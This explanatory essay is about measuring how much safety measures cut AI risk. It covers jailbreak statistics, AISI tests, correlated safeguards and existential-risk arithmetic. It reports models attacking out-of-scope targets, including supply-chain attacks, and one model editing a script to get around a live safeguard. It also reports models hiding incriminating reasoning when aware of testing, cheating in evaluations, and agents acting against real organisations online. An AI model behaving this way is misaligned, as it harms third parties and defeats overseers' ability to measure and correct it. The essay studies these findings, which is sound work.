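A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, describes a coding simulation that covered 54,218 tasks.

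AISI gave the models difficult cybersecurity challenges inside a simulation. According to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), Astra often considered which targets were within the scope of the challenge and then attacked targets outside it. Some of these were supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's systems depend on. The attacks reached no real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates of completed attacks in the table and adds that an older model, GPT-5.5, completed none. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the 29.2% rate was measured without one important safeguard.

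The four results can all be correct, because they concern different situations. According to OpenAI, Astra could cause severe harm through cyberattacks if a malicious person misused it or if it took unauthorised actions itself. The jailbreak tests are about misuse, and the other three are about the model's own actions. If each route had carried a 1% risk with Sol, and the risks had changed in proportion to the jailbreak results and AISI's results respectively, the risk from misuse would have fallen to 0.2% and the risk from unauthorised actions would have risen to 4.6%. The total would have risen from about 2% to almost 5%, even though a safeguard had improved nearly fivefold.

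Even the three tests of unauthorised actions give conflicting results. OpenAI says that Astra is better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, but AISI found that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than Sol. Nobody knows which set of tests better represents the situations in which an AI could do the most damage.

The total number of flags in the coding simulation is also a limited measure of risk. If the flags were independent and both models did the same tasks, the 95% range for the true reduction would be about 1.4 to 3.2 due to chance alone. Astra received fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords. In one flagged case, it changed a script to get around a safeguard on a live system. Someone concerned mainly about AI gaining unauthorized access to systems might reasonably find Astra more worrying.

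Some tests measure time instead of frequency, which makes the factor even harder to interpret. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, describes a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations in the time testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request. The time rose from minutes to several hours, but AISI still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

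How much this helps depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. Suppose the average time to a successful attack rises from 10 minutes to 400, and the chance of success is the same in every minute of an attack. An attacker who gives up after five minutes would have succeeded 39% of the time before and 1.2% after, a 32-fold reduction. An attacker who keeps trying for two days succeeds more than 99.9% of the time in both cases. AISI has since developed an automated method of finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, and a computer program can keep trying for a long time.

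### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness can make a reduction look larger than it is. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test. Testers will measure a failure rate of 0.5%. If more training teaches the model to recognise 99% of tests and changes nothing else, the measured rate will fall tenfold, to 0.05%, but the model will still misbehave 5% of the time in real use.

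Transformer reports that the model Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. Researchers often read a model's visible reasoning to find out whether it suspects a test, so they may lose the evidence they need to correct their measurements.

Hiding every sign of a test is difficult. AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of AISI's recent research, even though AISI had taken some precautions against this.

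Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI thinks Astra may have attacked some targets because it noticed signs of a simulation, where an attack would hurt nobody. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human supervisor would probably have said no. But Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI explicitly limited the challenge to a list of local systems.

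In one AISI evaluation, agents reached the live internet and acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber filters disabled, took the other two. Models can therefore cause this kind of trouble outside simulations, but a single challenge is weak evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

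### How many successful tests a low limit needs

Even if a model never recognised a test, testing alone could not show that a very low limit had been met. If each trial independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n trials without a failure. For large n, this rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

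After 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%, so a result of zero from few trials can mean little. If AISI had run GPT-5.5 fifty times, its record of no failures would still have been compatible with a true rate of up to 6%, nearly the rate AISI measured for Sol.

The next table uses $168 per trial to illustrate the cost. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives that figure as the median cost of a run by a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on AISI's hardest hacking test.

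| Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed without a failure | Cost at $168 per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $5 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $500 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | $50 billion |

One failure among the trials raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so testers would then need more than half as many trials again.

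A hundredfold reduction is easy to confirm for common failures and very hard to confirm for rare ones. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, 3,000 runs without a failure are enough to show that a new method has cut the rate to 0.1%. If the original rate is one in a million, showing the same improvement takes 300 million such runs. The failures that matter most for extinction are presumably rare, since frequent attempts would already have been noticed or succeeded.

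The last row of the table also understates the problem when the limit applies to a year of use, because each trial would then have to represent a whole year. If a model performs a million tasks a year and could cause a disaster in any of them, a limit of one in 100 million a year allows a failure rate of only one in 100 trillion per task.

Engineers met this problem long before modern AI. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* why testing can't show that software is as reliable as aviation demands. By the rule of three, showing that a program fails at most once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, observers who began with almost no other information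 should give it only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without a failure.

AI developers can run many copies of a system at once more cheaply than aircraft makers can. A million copies would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But the rule of three applies only if the tests sample the conditions of real use. If nobody thinks to test a model in a position where it could seize power, running more copies won't reveal that failure.

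Developers can add other kinds of evidence, such as proofs, studies of a model's internal workings and records of how they trained it. This could justify more confidence than the test results alone, but someone has to explain how much more. Feakins and colleagues criticise one safety case because it claims that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and cites evidence for this, but gives no argument connecting the two.

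### Safeguards that fail together

Developers may combine several weaker safeguards to avoid the work of proving that one is almost perfect. If their failures were independent, four safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10,000 times. Testers could check each one with a few hundred trials.

Now suppose that in 1% of cases a common cause defeats all four safeguards, such as an AI gaining control of the computer they all run on. The chance that all four fail is then about 1%, a hundred times higher than if they failed independently, although each one still fails only 10% of the time. The second safeguard fails 18% of the time once the first has failed, and the third fails 59% of the time once the first two have. The fourth fails 94% of the time once the other three have, so it adds almost no protection in the situations that require it.

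Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal whether they tend to fail together. Programmers face a similar difficulty when they write several versions of a program so that the others still work when one fails. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions that students had written separately. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

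*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure meant to account for this problem. It defines a safeguard's reduction factor as the probability of catastrophe without the safeguard divided by the probability with it, for one route to failure over a fixed period. The paper allows the factors of several safeguards to be multiplied only if the safeguards act on different steps of the route and hardly affect one another. Otherwise, the safeguards have to be modeled together.

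In one example, Karim and colleagues simulate a warehouse robot with corrupted sensor data. The safeguards reduce the probability of a catastrophic failure within 0.75 seconds by a factor of about 1.5. The researchers used default values for the risks, so their scores are useful only for comparing one design with another. The method shows which numbers a developer would need, but the developer still has to obtain them.

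The same arithmetic applies to humanity's chances as a whole. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues describe four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough for people to survive:

- Scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any AI that has such a goal.

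They estimate the risk of destruction over a few thousand years, and they count a lasting loss of human autonomy as destruction. To get the risk, they multiply the chances that each of the four layers fails, given that the earlier layers have failed. A strong optimist who gives every layer a 90% chance of working gets a 0.01% risk. A moderate optimist who gives each a 50% chance gets 6.25%, and a pessimist who gives each 10% gets 66%. The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates of the chance that a single layer fails differ only by a factor of nine.

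Because each estimate already assumes that the earlier layers have failed, the calculation doesn't require the layers to be independent. But people may mistakenly estimate each layer on its own and multiply the results. A fierce race between countries, for example, could prevent a ban, leave too little time for alignment and lead companies to relax their monitoring. Someone who thinks monitoring works 90% of the time should ask how well it would work if a ban and alignment had both failed.

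A safety layer that works can weaken another layer. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody halts development, and a stronger AI gets past the same technology in 2040. Anyone who measured safety by counting prevented disasters would have judged the technology excellent for those ten years.

### Whether a gain carries over to later models

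That scenario depends on a safeguard that works on one generation of AI and fails on a later one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar failure once an AI becomes able to take over, while Christiano expects lessons from weaker models to remain useful. Nobody can yet test either prediction on a superintelligence, but ordinary model upgrades provide some evidence.

AISI's results give reason not to assume that good behaviour carries over to newer models. The share of runs with a completed attack rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the increase may reflect ability rather than willingness, since a weaker model might attempt an attack and fail to finish it. If so, the older models seemed safe partly because they were incompetent, and that kind of safety disappears as models improve.

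Defences can also become outdated quickly. AISI spent five months building the simulated company network for its hardest hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which by the same statistics implies a true success rate of at least 78%. A company that had tested such a network only against Sol would have seen no break-ins, but the network would not have stopped the next model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

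Some safeguards don't even last for the life of a single model. In October 2026, AISI reported on removing dangerous material from the training data of biological models that anyone can download. It found that this worked, but not necessarily after someone trained the model further.

Developers can carry forward what they learn even when a particular result doesn't last. OpenAI retested Astra on the jailbreaks that had worked in earlier testing, then used automated attackers to search for new ones. AISI based its simulation on real incidents and thinks its methods could find many more failures of the same kind. But AISI says it is an "urgent and open technical question" how to spot failures that no earlier model has shown. Retesting shows whether developers have fixed the problems they know about, so the reduction factor it gives covers only those problems.

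The methods of measurement may also become less reliable. AISI warns that sandboxes and monitoring could weaken as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. It has found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability. It has also found that models can do more when testers let them use more computing power, so a reduction in risk measured with little computing power might shrink when someone uses more.

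### Counting safety knowledge

In two papers from November 2026, Gan assumes that safety gains carry over to later AIs and works out what would follow. In his model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard of every later AI by e^(−S). Each unit of knowledge therefore lowers the natural logarithm of the hazard by one. Adding 0.69 units halves the hazard, adding 2.3 divides it by ten, and adding 4.6 divides it by a hundred.

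These units are convenient because they turn multiplication into addition. Two separate discoveries that each cut the hazard tenfold add up to 4.6 units, a hundredfold cut. The total is smaller if they prevent the same failures, as with overlapping safeguards. The units also let us ask how much safety a month of research adds.

In Gan's scenario, safety research advances by 0.086 units a month, and each month's progress removes 8.3% of every later hazard. At that rate, a hundredfold cut in hazard takes about 53 months. This assumes that 5% of a lab's computing power goes to safety research. Because returns diminish, putting all of it into safety would multiply the rate by only 2.7, and the same cut would still take almost 20 months.

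The figure of 0.086 comes from the AI Futures Project's judgments that the risk is 75% at full speed and about 40% with safety cases. These risks correspond to cumulative hazards of 1.386 and 0.511. Gan treats the safety-case system as a year-long pause during which safety research continues. The year of waiting adds 0.018 to the hazard, so the year's research has to reduce the 1.386 to 0.493, or 36% of its starting value. That takes 1.03 units of knowledge, or 0.086 a month for 12 months.

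The result depends heavily on those judgments. If the AI Futures Project had guessed that safety cases would lower the risk to 60%, the same equation would give 0.037 units a month, and a hundredfold cut would take ten and a half years. A guess of 20% would give 0.157 units, and the same cut would take less than two and a half years. Nobody has measured the true rate. Gan cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago, but a regulator can't turn that into a number.

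The uncertainty matters because the limit in his scenario requires a 57-fold cut in the danger of operating the final model. If research is less than about 0.57 times as productive as he assumes, no policy can achieve this cut by his deadline, even one that devotes all computing power to safety. A regulator who can't rule this out can't honestly promise both the limit and the deadline.

The result also depends on the assumption that knowledge carries over as models change. Suppose 2% of the stock of knowledge became useless each month. If 0.086 units were added each month, the stock would never exceed 4.3 units, because at that level losses would equal gains. The hazard would fall at most 74-fold, so a hundredfold cut would never be reached. Gan finds that his guarantees become harder to achieve when knowledge loses value in this way.

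### Critics of the baseline numbers

These calculations start from estimates of extinction risk from AI, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past journeys, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. There is no record of events similar to extinction by AI and no accepted theory of it, so estimates of its risk rest only on personal judgment.

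Nobody can check that judgment against a track record, either. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain every day soon finds out whether it rains on one day in ten. But humanity will most likely survive the decade whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 20%, so its survival will hardly show which estimate was right. The calculations in *AI Survival Stories* also support the critics, because modest differences of opinion about each layer produce estimates of risk ranging from one in 10,000 to 66%.

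Experts can also be wrong about much nearer events. AISI knew its own hacking test better than anyone, but its prediction for 2026 was wrong. This supports the critics' view that experts can't forecast AI reliably, but it doesn't justify complacency, because the danger arrived sooner than AISI expected.

One reply is that a low estimate of the risk needs as much defence as a high one. Cappelen and colleagues consider someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that scientific barriers or a ban will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. To put the total risk below 5%, that person must also believe that alignment or monitoring would save humanity more than 75% of the time if AI did become that powerful. Someone who refuses to give a number still faces this problem, because deciding how much to spend on safety means acting as if the risk lies in some range.

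Another reply is that some decisions don't require an exact estimate of the baseline risk. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of extinction, but its downsides are comparable to losing 100,000 lives. With 8 billion people at risk, the measure is worth adopting if the baseline risk is above one in 40,000. Someone who can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 20% may still be confident that it is above one in 40,000.

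Researchers can also estimate a reduction factor without agreeing on the baseline risk. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates that moving computing power from customers to safety research early on would lower a 75% risk to 51%, or a 25% risk to 14%. Both changes divide the cumulative hazard by about 1.9. The factors match because of how he built the model, which he describes as "a conditional scenario built from risk judgments", so the match isn't evidence about the world. But it shows how people who start from very different estimates could agree about the value of a safety measure.

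These replies work for comparing safety measures. They are much weaker support for a claim that the remaining risk is below a fixed limit, because that claim requires an estimate of the baseline risk as well as the factor by which the measures reduce it.

### Data that would help

The most useful data on whether a safety method transfers between models would come from applying it unchanged to several successive models and measuring the reduction in misbehaviour each time. If the method cut misbehaviour 30-fold, 28-fold and 25-fold in three successive models, people would have some reason to expect it to help with a fourth. Reductions of 30-fold, 10-fold and 3-fold would suggest it was about to stop working. Researchers would need to publish their predictions before each test so they could not explain away a bad result afterwards.

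Companies could also report how many tasks their models perform and how many incidents occur at each level of severity. AISI's count of 10 runs in 122 and OpenAI's count of 34 flags in 54,218 tasks are informative because they include the total number of attempts. If mild, moderate and serious incidents all became rarer at the same rate over several models, it would be more reasonable to suppose that catastrophic incidents had become rarer too.

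Researchers could estimate how much evaluation awareness distorts test results by comparing how often the same misbehaviour appears in tests and in records of real use. If a model broke a rule in 0.1% of tests and 1% of comparable real tasks, the tests would understate the rate tenfold. Researchers could then check whether the gap grows from one model to the next. This method only works for misbehaviour that somebody detects in real use, so it would miss a model that hid its actions well both in tests and in real use.

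Researchers need to test safeguards jointly, by having attackers try to get past all of them at once and recording which ones fail together. A few hundred attempts would be enough to reveal a common cause that defeats every safeguard 1% of the time, but not one that does so once in a million attempts.

Repeated measurements of this kind could eventually replace Gan's assumed 0.086 with an estimate. If safety teams recorded how much work went into each method and how much it lowered the rate of serious incidents in later models, they could calculate the units gained per month. This estimate would cover incidents that people survived, so applying it to extinction would still require an argument that both have the same causes.

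## Whether the remaining risk adds up over time

Even a well-measured reduction in risk covers only a stated period, and people may use advanced AI for much longer. A danger that is very unlikely on any one day can become almost certain to occur if it is present every day for long enough. Yampolskiy's case against partial safety relies on this. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people can keep up with AI's dangers "for a while", but that they would have to stay 100% safe indefinitely.

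### A billion decisions a second

Suppose each decision that a system makes has a probability p of being a fatal error. If errors are independent, the system gets through n decisions safely with probability (1 − p)^n, just as a model gets through n tests, so the chance of at least one fatal error is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−np), where np is the average number of fatal errors. If np is 1, the chance of disaster is 63%. If np is 0.01, it is 1%.

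Yampolskiy's billion decisions a second for a hundred years come to about 3 × 10^18 decisions. To keep the chance of a fatal error below 1%, p has to be below about 3 × 10^-21, or one fatal error in 300 billion billion decisions. Nobody could confirm such a rate by testing, because by the rule of three the system would have to run for about 30,000 years without a fatal error.

Making the system a hundred times safer can achieve very little here. At one fatal error per trillion decisions, it would destroy everyone after 17 minutes on average, and at one per hundred trillion, after 28 hours.

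### What the calculation assumes

Most errors are survivable, so the calculation should use the much smaller probability of a fatal one. Developers can limit how often a system is in a position to do irreversible harm. If only a million of its decisions in a century could be fatal, each could carry a risk of one in 100 million and the total would still be 1%. That allowed risk is about three trillion times higher than 3 × 10^-21. But developers would have to know which decisions were dangerous, and Yampolskiy expects a superintelligence to find a route that nobody thought to defend.

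Whether errors are independent matters just as much. Two systems could both average one fatal error per trillion decisions. In the first, errors occur independently, so there is a 97% chance of disaster within an hour. The second has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that causes fatal errors a hundred times as often, and a 99% chance of containing no fatal flaw, in which case it would run safely for a century, or for a million years.

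Real systems probably fall between these two. A trained network makes all its decisions with the same learned settings, so if it has handled a million similar requests safely, it will probably handle the next one safely too. Each unfamiliar situation, however, is a new chance for something to go wrong. The total risk may therefore depend less on the number of decisions than on the number of unfamiliar situations, which is far smaller.

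The chance of at least one fatal error can't exceed np, however the errors are related. When errors are independent, the chance is fairly close to that limit, so Yampolskiy's calculation, which assumes independence, is close to the worst case for a given error rate.

Layered protection fails only if every layer does, so shared causes raise the risk by making the layers more likely to fail together. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that because of how the four layers in *AI Survival Stories* relate to one another, someone with no idea how well each one works should put the risk higher than it first appears. With repeated decisions, a single failure is enough, and a shared cause tends to lower the risk by bunching failures together, which leaves a better chance of having none.

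People can also catch some errors before they do harm. If a system makes one fatal error per trillion decisions, monitors could miss only about three in a billion of those errors to keep the century's risk at 1%. Three monitors that each missed one in 1,000 would be enough if their failures were independent, but that independence is hard to arrange.

Finally, p can change. Developers who fix flaws lower it, while a system that rewrites itself, or faces ever more skilful attackers, may raise it. Let p₁ be the chance of disaster in the first period, p₂ the chance in the second if there was no disaster in the first, and so on. The chance of surviving every period is then:

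(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If no single period is certain to be fatal, this product stays above zero when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite, and falls to zero when it is infinite. A risk can therefore stay above zero forever without making disaster inevitable. Yampolskiy may be right that nobody can make a superintelligence completely safe, but it doesn't follow that one must eventually fail.

### Constant and falling risk

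Even a small yearly risk adds up over time. If the risk is 1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a century. Cutting the risk a hundredfold, to 0.01% a year, raises that chance to 99%, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years is still only 37%. If a risk is constant, making it a hundred times smaller means it takes a hundred times as long to add up to the same total. Such a cut would give almost everything to someone who mainly wants their grandchildren to live, but very little to someone who hopes humanity will last for millions of years.

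The outlook is completely different if the risk keeps falling. In each row of the table, the risk is 1% in the first century.

| Risk in later centuries | Total risk over 10 centuries | Over 1,000 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 9.6% | 99.996% | 100% |
| Falls by a tenth each century | 6.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Halves each century | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% divided by the number of the century | 2.9% | 7.2% | 100% |

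The last row shows why "eventually certain" can be misleading. The risk falls too slowly for its sum to be finite, so catastrophe is eventually certain. But humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 10^30 centuries, long after the stars have burned out.

The row in which risk falls by a tenth comes from Toby Ord. According to *What is existential security*, a forum post that collects passages from his book, he uses the term existential security for a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". Ord treats the total risk over humanity's whole future as a budget that each generation should spend sparingly. A constant risk of 1% a century would use up that budget, because humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived.

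Ord calls zero risk an impossible target and warns that trying to reach it might be counterproductive. He wants people to get through the immediate danger first, then build safeguards that keep lowering the risk. This doesn't have to take more effort every century, because some achievements, such as institutions that manage new dangers well, protect many later generations. The number of dangerous technologies left to invent may also be limited.

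A constant risk could also be low enough. *What is existential security* gives the example of a risk of one in 100 trillion a year, which adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years. That is a million times lower than the yearly risk from asteroids and comets, so no one should expect to achieve it soon.

### Risk per month and risk per step

Gan's model includes both state risk and step risk. State risk builds up every month that an AI of a given capability is in use, because the AI has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions and people have repeated chances to misuse it. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself, however long it takes.

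Suppose AI must advance through ten steps in capability, each with a 1% risk, and using it adds a risk of 0.1% a month. If the ten steps take 18 months, the total risk is 11%. If they take five years, it rises to 15%, because the steps carry the same risk but people are exposed to the monthly risk for longer. Going slowly lowers the total risk only if people use the extra time to make AI safer. If the additional research halved both risks throughout, the total risk over five years would be 7.7%.

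In Gan's model, the danger ends when AI reaches its final level of capability. One commenter on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argued that something similar could happen, because if the first superhuman AI doesn't destroy humanity, people will have an ally that can match any later AI and has a head start. Another commenter expected AI under human control to enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

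On this view, humanity faces the danger from superintelligence once. A design with a 0.1% chance of failure would leave a total risk of about 0.1%, however long people used it, and a hundredfold reduction in that single risk would be permanent.

That conclusion assumes that the controlled AI stays under control, that its owners don't go on to build something stronger and less safe, and that nobody else can build a dangerous one. Gan's reasons for including state risk also still apply after capability stops rising, since people can misuse a finished system. The policy in his paper that leaves an 8% risk over the whole race ends with a hazard of 0.049 a month. If half of that hazard continued for another year, without safety research lowering it further, it would bring a further 25% chance of catastrophe.

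Yampolskiy doesn't expect AI development to reach a final step. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that developers might do a good job with the next few models, but that AI would keep improving and eventually modify itself. He also expects safety to fall further behind, because developers can get a better model by using ten times the computing power, but a safety organisation with ten times the money doesn't get ten times the results. If each step is at least as dangerous as the one before, the risks add up without limit, and his conclusion follows.

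### What a reduction is worth if danger continues

Thorstad uses the arithmetic of continuing danger to question how much people gain by reducing existential risk. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he starts with a simple model, which he credits to Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of reaching the end of the i-th century is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is:

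v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged, the gain is f times v, whatever the original risk was. For a hundredfold cut, f is 0.99, so the gain is 0.99v. If the original risk is 20%, this cut raises the chance of surviving the century by 19.8 percentage points. Survival is worth 5v (v for this century plus an expected 4v afterwards), and 19.8% of 5v is 0.99v. If the original risk is lower, the cut prevents fewer catastrophes, but each one would have destroyed a longer future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

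| Risk per century | Value of the future | After a hundredfold cut for one century | After a permanent hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 4.99v | 499v |
| 2% | 49v | 49.99v | 4,999v |
| 0.2% | 499v | 499.99v | 49,999v |

Lowering this century's risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less to pessimists. A one-point cut is worth 0.5v if the risk is 2% a century, but only 0.05v if it is 20%.

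The table shows that the extra value of a guarantee over a large reduction depends on whether the reduction is permanent. Removing this century's risk completely is worth v, so a hundredfold cut for the century provides 99% of the benefit, as it did in the calculation of lives saved. But at a starting risk of 20%, a permanent hundredfold cut makes the future worth 499v, a permanent thousandfold cut makes it worth 4,999v, and removing the risk for ever gives it infinite value in this model. People who insist on eliminating the last of the risk therefore have a stronger case if the danger continues indefinitely and they care about the very distant future.

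In practice a reduction may last several centuries but not for ever. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has extended the model to examine how the value of a reduction depends on how long it lasts. In Thorstad's version, cutting the risk a hundredfold from 20% for ten centuries raises the value of the future from 4v to 13.8v, so each century of protection adds roughly one v.

Assuming that later centuries are more valuable doesn't support the pessimist's case either. Suppose the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Thorstad calculates that cutting the risk in one century by a tenth is then worth 0.5v if the risk is 20% per century and 500v if it is 0.02%, where v is the value of the first century.

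Thorstad concludes that pessimism about existential risk weakens the claim that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) quotes him as saying that this doesn't mean people should ignore the risk. The value of a whole century of human life is enormous. He also accepts that some efforts may be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today. Gowers's calculation counts only those people, so Thorstad's argument doesn't affect it.

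### A temporary period of danger

The best way for a pessimist to avoid Thorstad's conclusion is to argue that the high risk will soon end. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations that acquire the power to destroy themselves and either learn to control it or perish.

Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century afterwards. A hundredfold cut in this century's risk is then worth about 1,600v, because it helps humanity reach a long period of safety. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only about 30v, and if it lasts 50, about 1v, because humanity would probably not survive the remaining dangerous centuries anyway. Even if the dangerous period lasts just two centuries, the cut is worth only 16v if the later risk is 1% a century instead of 0.01%.

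Thorstad finds no convincing reason to expect such a short period followed by such a large fall. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so powerful, and future technology will be more powerful still. He considers three reasons for optimism:

- Humanity may grow wiser. Thorstad replies that familiar improvements are too small. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would make each of them care about at most 20 times as many people.
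- Richer societies may spend more on safety. Thorstad takes this argument, based on an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, most seriously. But in that model consumption causes the risk, whereas most pessimists blame technology, and some safety technologies are dangerous themselves. A device for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it.
- People may settle other planets. This would protect them against asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligence that already controlled Earth.

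Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, saying in a footnote that it raises too many issues for one paper. Readers of a summary by Riley Harris objected that this possibility is the main reason most people expect the danger to be temporary. One reader defended the omission on the grounds that a paper can't settle every dispute about AI. But the omission matters a great deal here because, if superintelligence is a single dangerous step that leads to lasting safety, Thorstad's own formula gives safety work a very high value.

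### Uncertainty about the future rate

Several critics reply that nobody knows the risk in later centuries, and that this uncertainty alone improves humanity's prospects. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, begins with the *Stern Review*, a British government report on climate change that assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity would have less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high.

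Suppose annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is almost zero at the higher rate and 37% at the lower one, so its overall chance is the average of the two, or 18%. Averaging the rates first, to 0.055%, would wrongly give 0.4%. Over long periods, the chance of survival depends mostly on the lowest plausible rate. Anyone who survived that long would also have strong evidence that the lower rate was the true one. One commenter on Thorstad's post compared this with a basketball team that wins far more games than expected, since such a team is usually better than people thought and not just lucky.

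This is a good objection to predictions of certain doom, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's point about the value of reducing risk. In his simple model, cutting risk a hundredfold for one century is worth 0.99v at any constant rate of risk, so not knowing the rate doesn't change the value. Another commenter pointed out that safety work in a world that is always dangerous prevents many catastrophes but doesn't secure a long future, while a world that is always safe has a long future but little risk to remove. Multiplying the risk from the first world by the future from the second exaggerates the benefit.

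The benefit is much larger only if the risk might be high now and low later. *X-risk agnosticism* argues that people should give some weight to that possibility as well as to constant risk. The weight can be small. In the example with two dangerous centuries, a 10% chance that risk follows this pattern adds about 160v to the value of a hundredfold cut, a 1% chance adds 16v, and a chance of one in 100,000 adds only about 0.016v.

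Thorstad replies that such uncertainty could lower the value of reducing risk by three to ten orders of magnitude. He also argues that a vague belief that the world will become safer isn't enough, because the value depends on how soon and how far the risk falls. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why it should be 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the writer answered that it was a subjective judgement.

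In the discussion of his post, Thorstad also said that in most models, humanity avoids eventual extinction only if the risk falls at least exponentially, and quickly. Mathematically, a slower fall can be enough. If the risk in the nth century is 1% divided by n squared (1%, 0.25%, 0.11% and so on), the total over all centuries is only 1.6%. But he is right to ask what would cause the fall, since no formula can show that people will keep making the world safer.

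### What would settle the matter

Developers could test whether the failures of today's AI build up with use, although nobody can observe the risk over thousands of centuries. They could keep one model unchanged for several years and record serious incidents per million tasks. If the rate stayed the same, failures would accumulate for as long as people used the model. If almost all the incidents came in the first few months and fixes then brought the rate close to zero, most of the danger would come from introducing new models. Companies usually replace models too quickly to collect such a record, so they would have to keep some in use longer.

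Comparing successive models would show whether the risk per generation is falling. If the estimated chance of disaster were 1% for one generation and halved with each new one, the total would stay below 2%. If the chance stayed at 1% per generation, the total would reach 39% after fifty generations. A decline over a few generations wouldn't prove that the risk would keep falling, but a flat or rising risk would be strong evidence against assuming a decline.

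The claim that danger ends with the first controlled superintelligence is harder to test. Researchers could use simulations to test whether a trusted AI reliably detects and stops a stronger, hostile one, and how large a lead it needs. They would also need evidence that governments and companies could stop increasing AI capability at a chosen level, because an AI can't protect people from a stronger system that its own developers insist on building.

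## Whether rules should demand certainty or reduction

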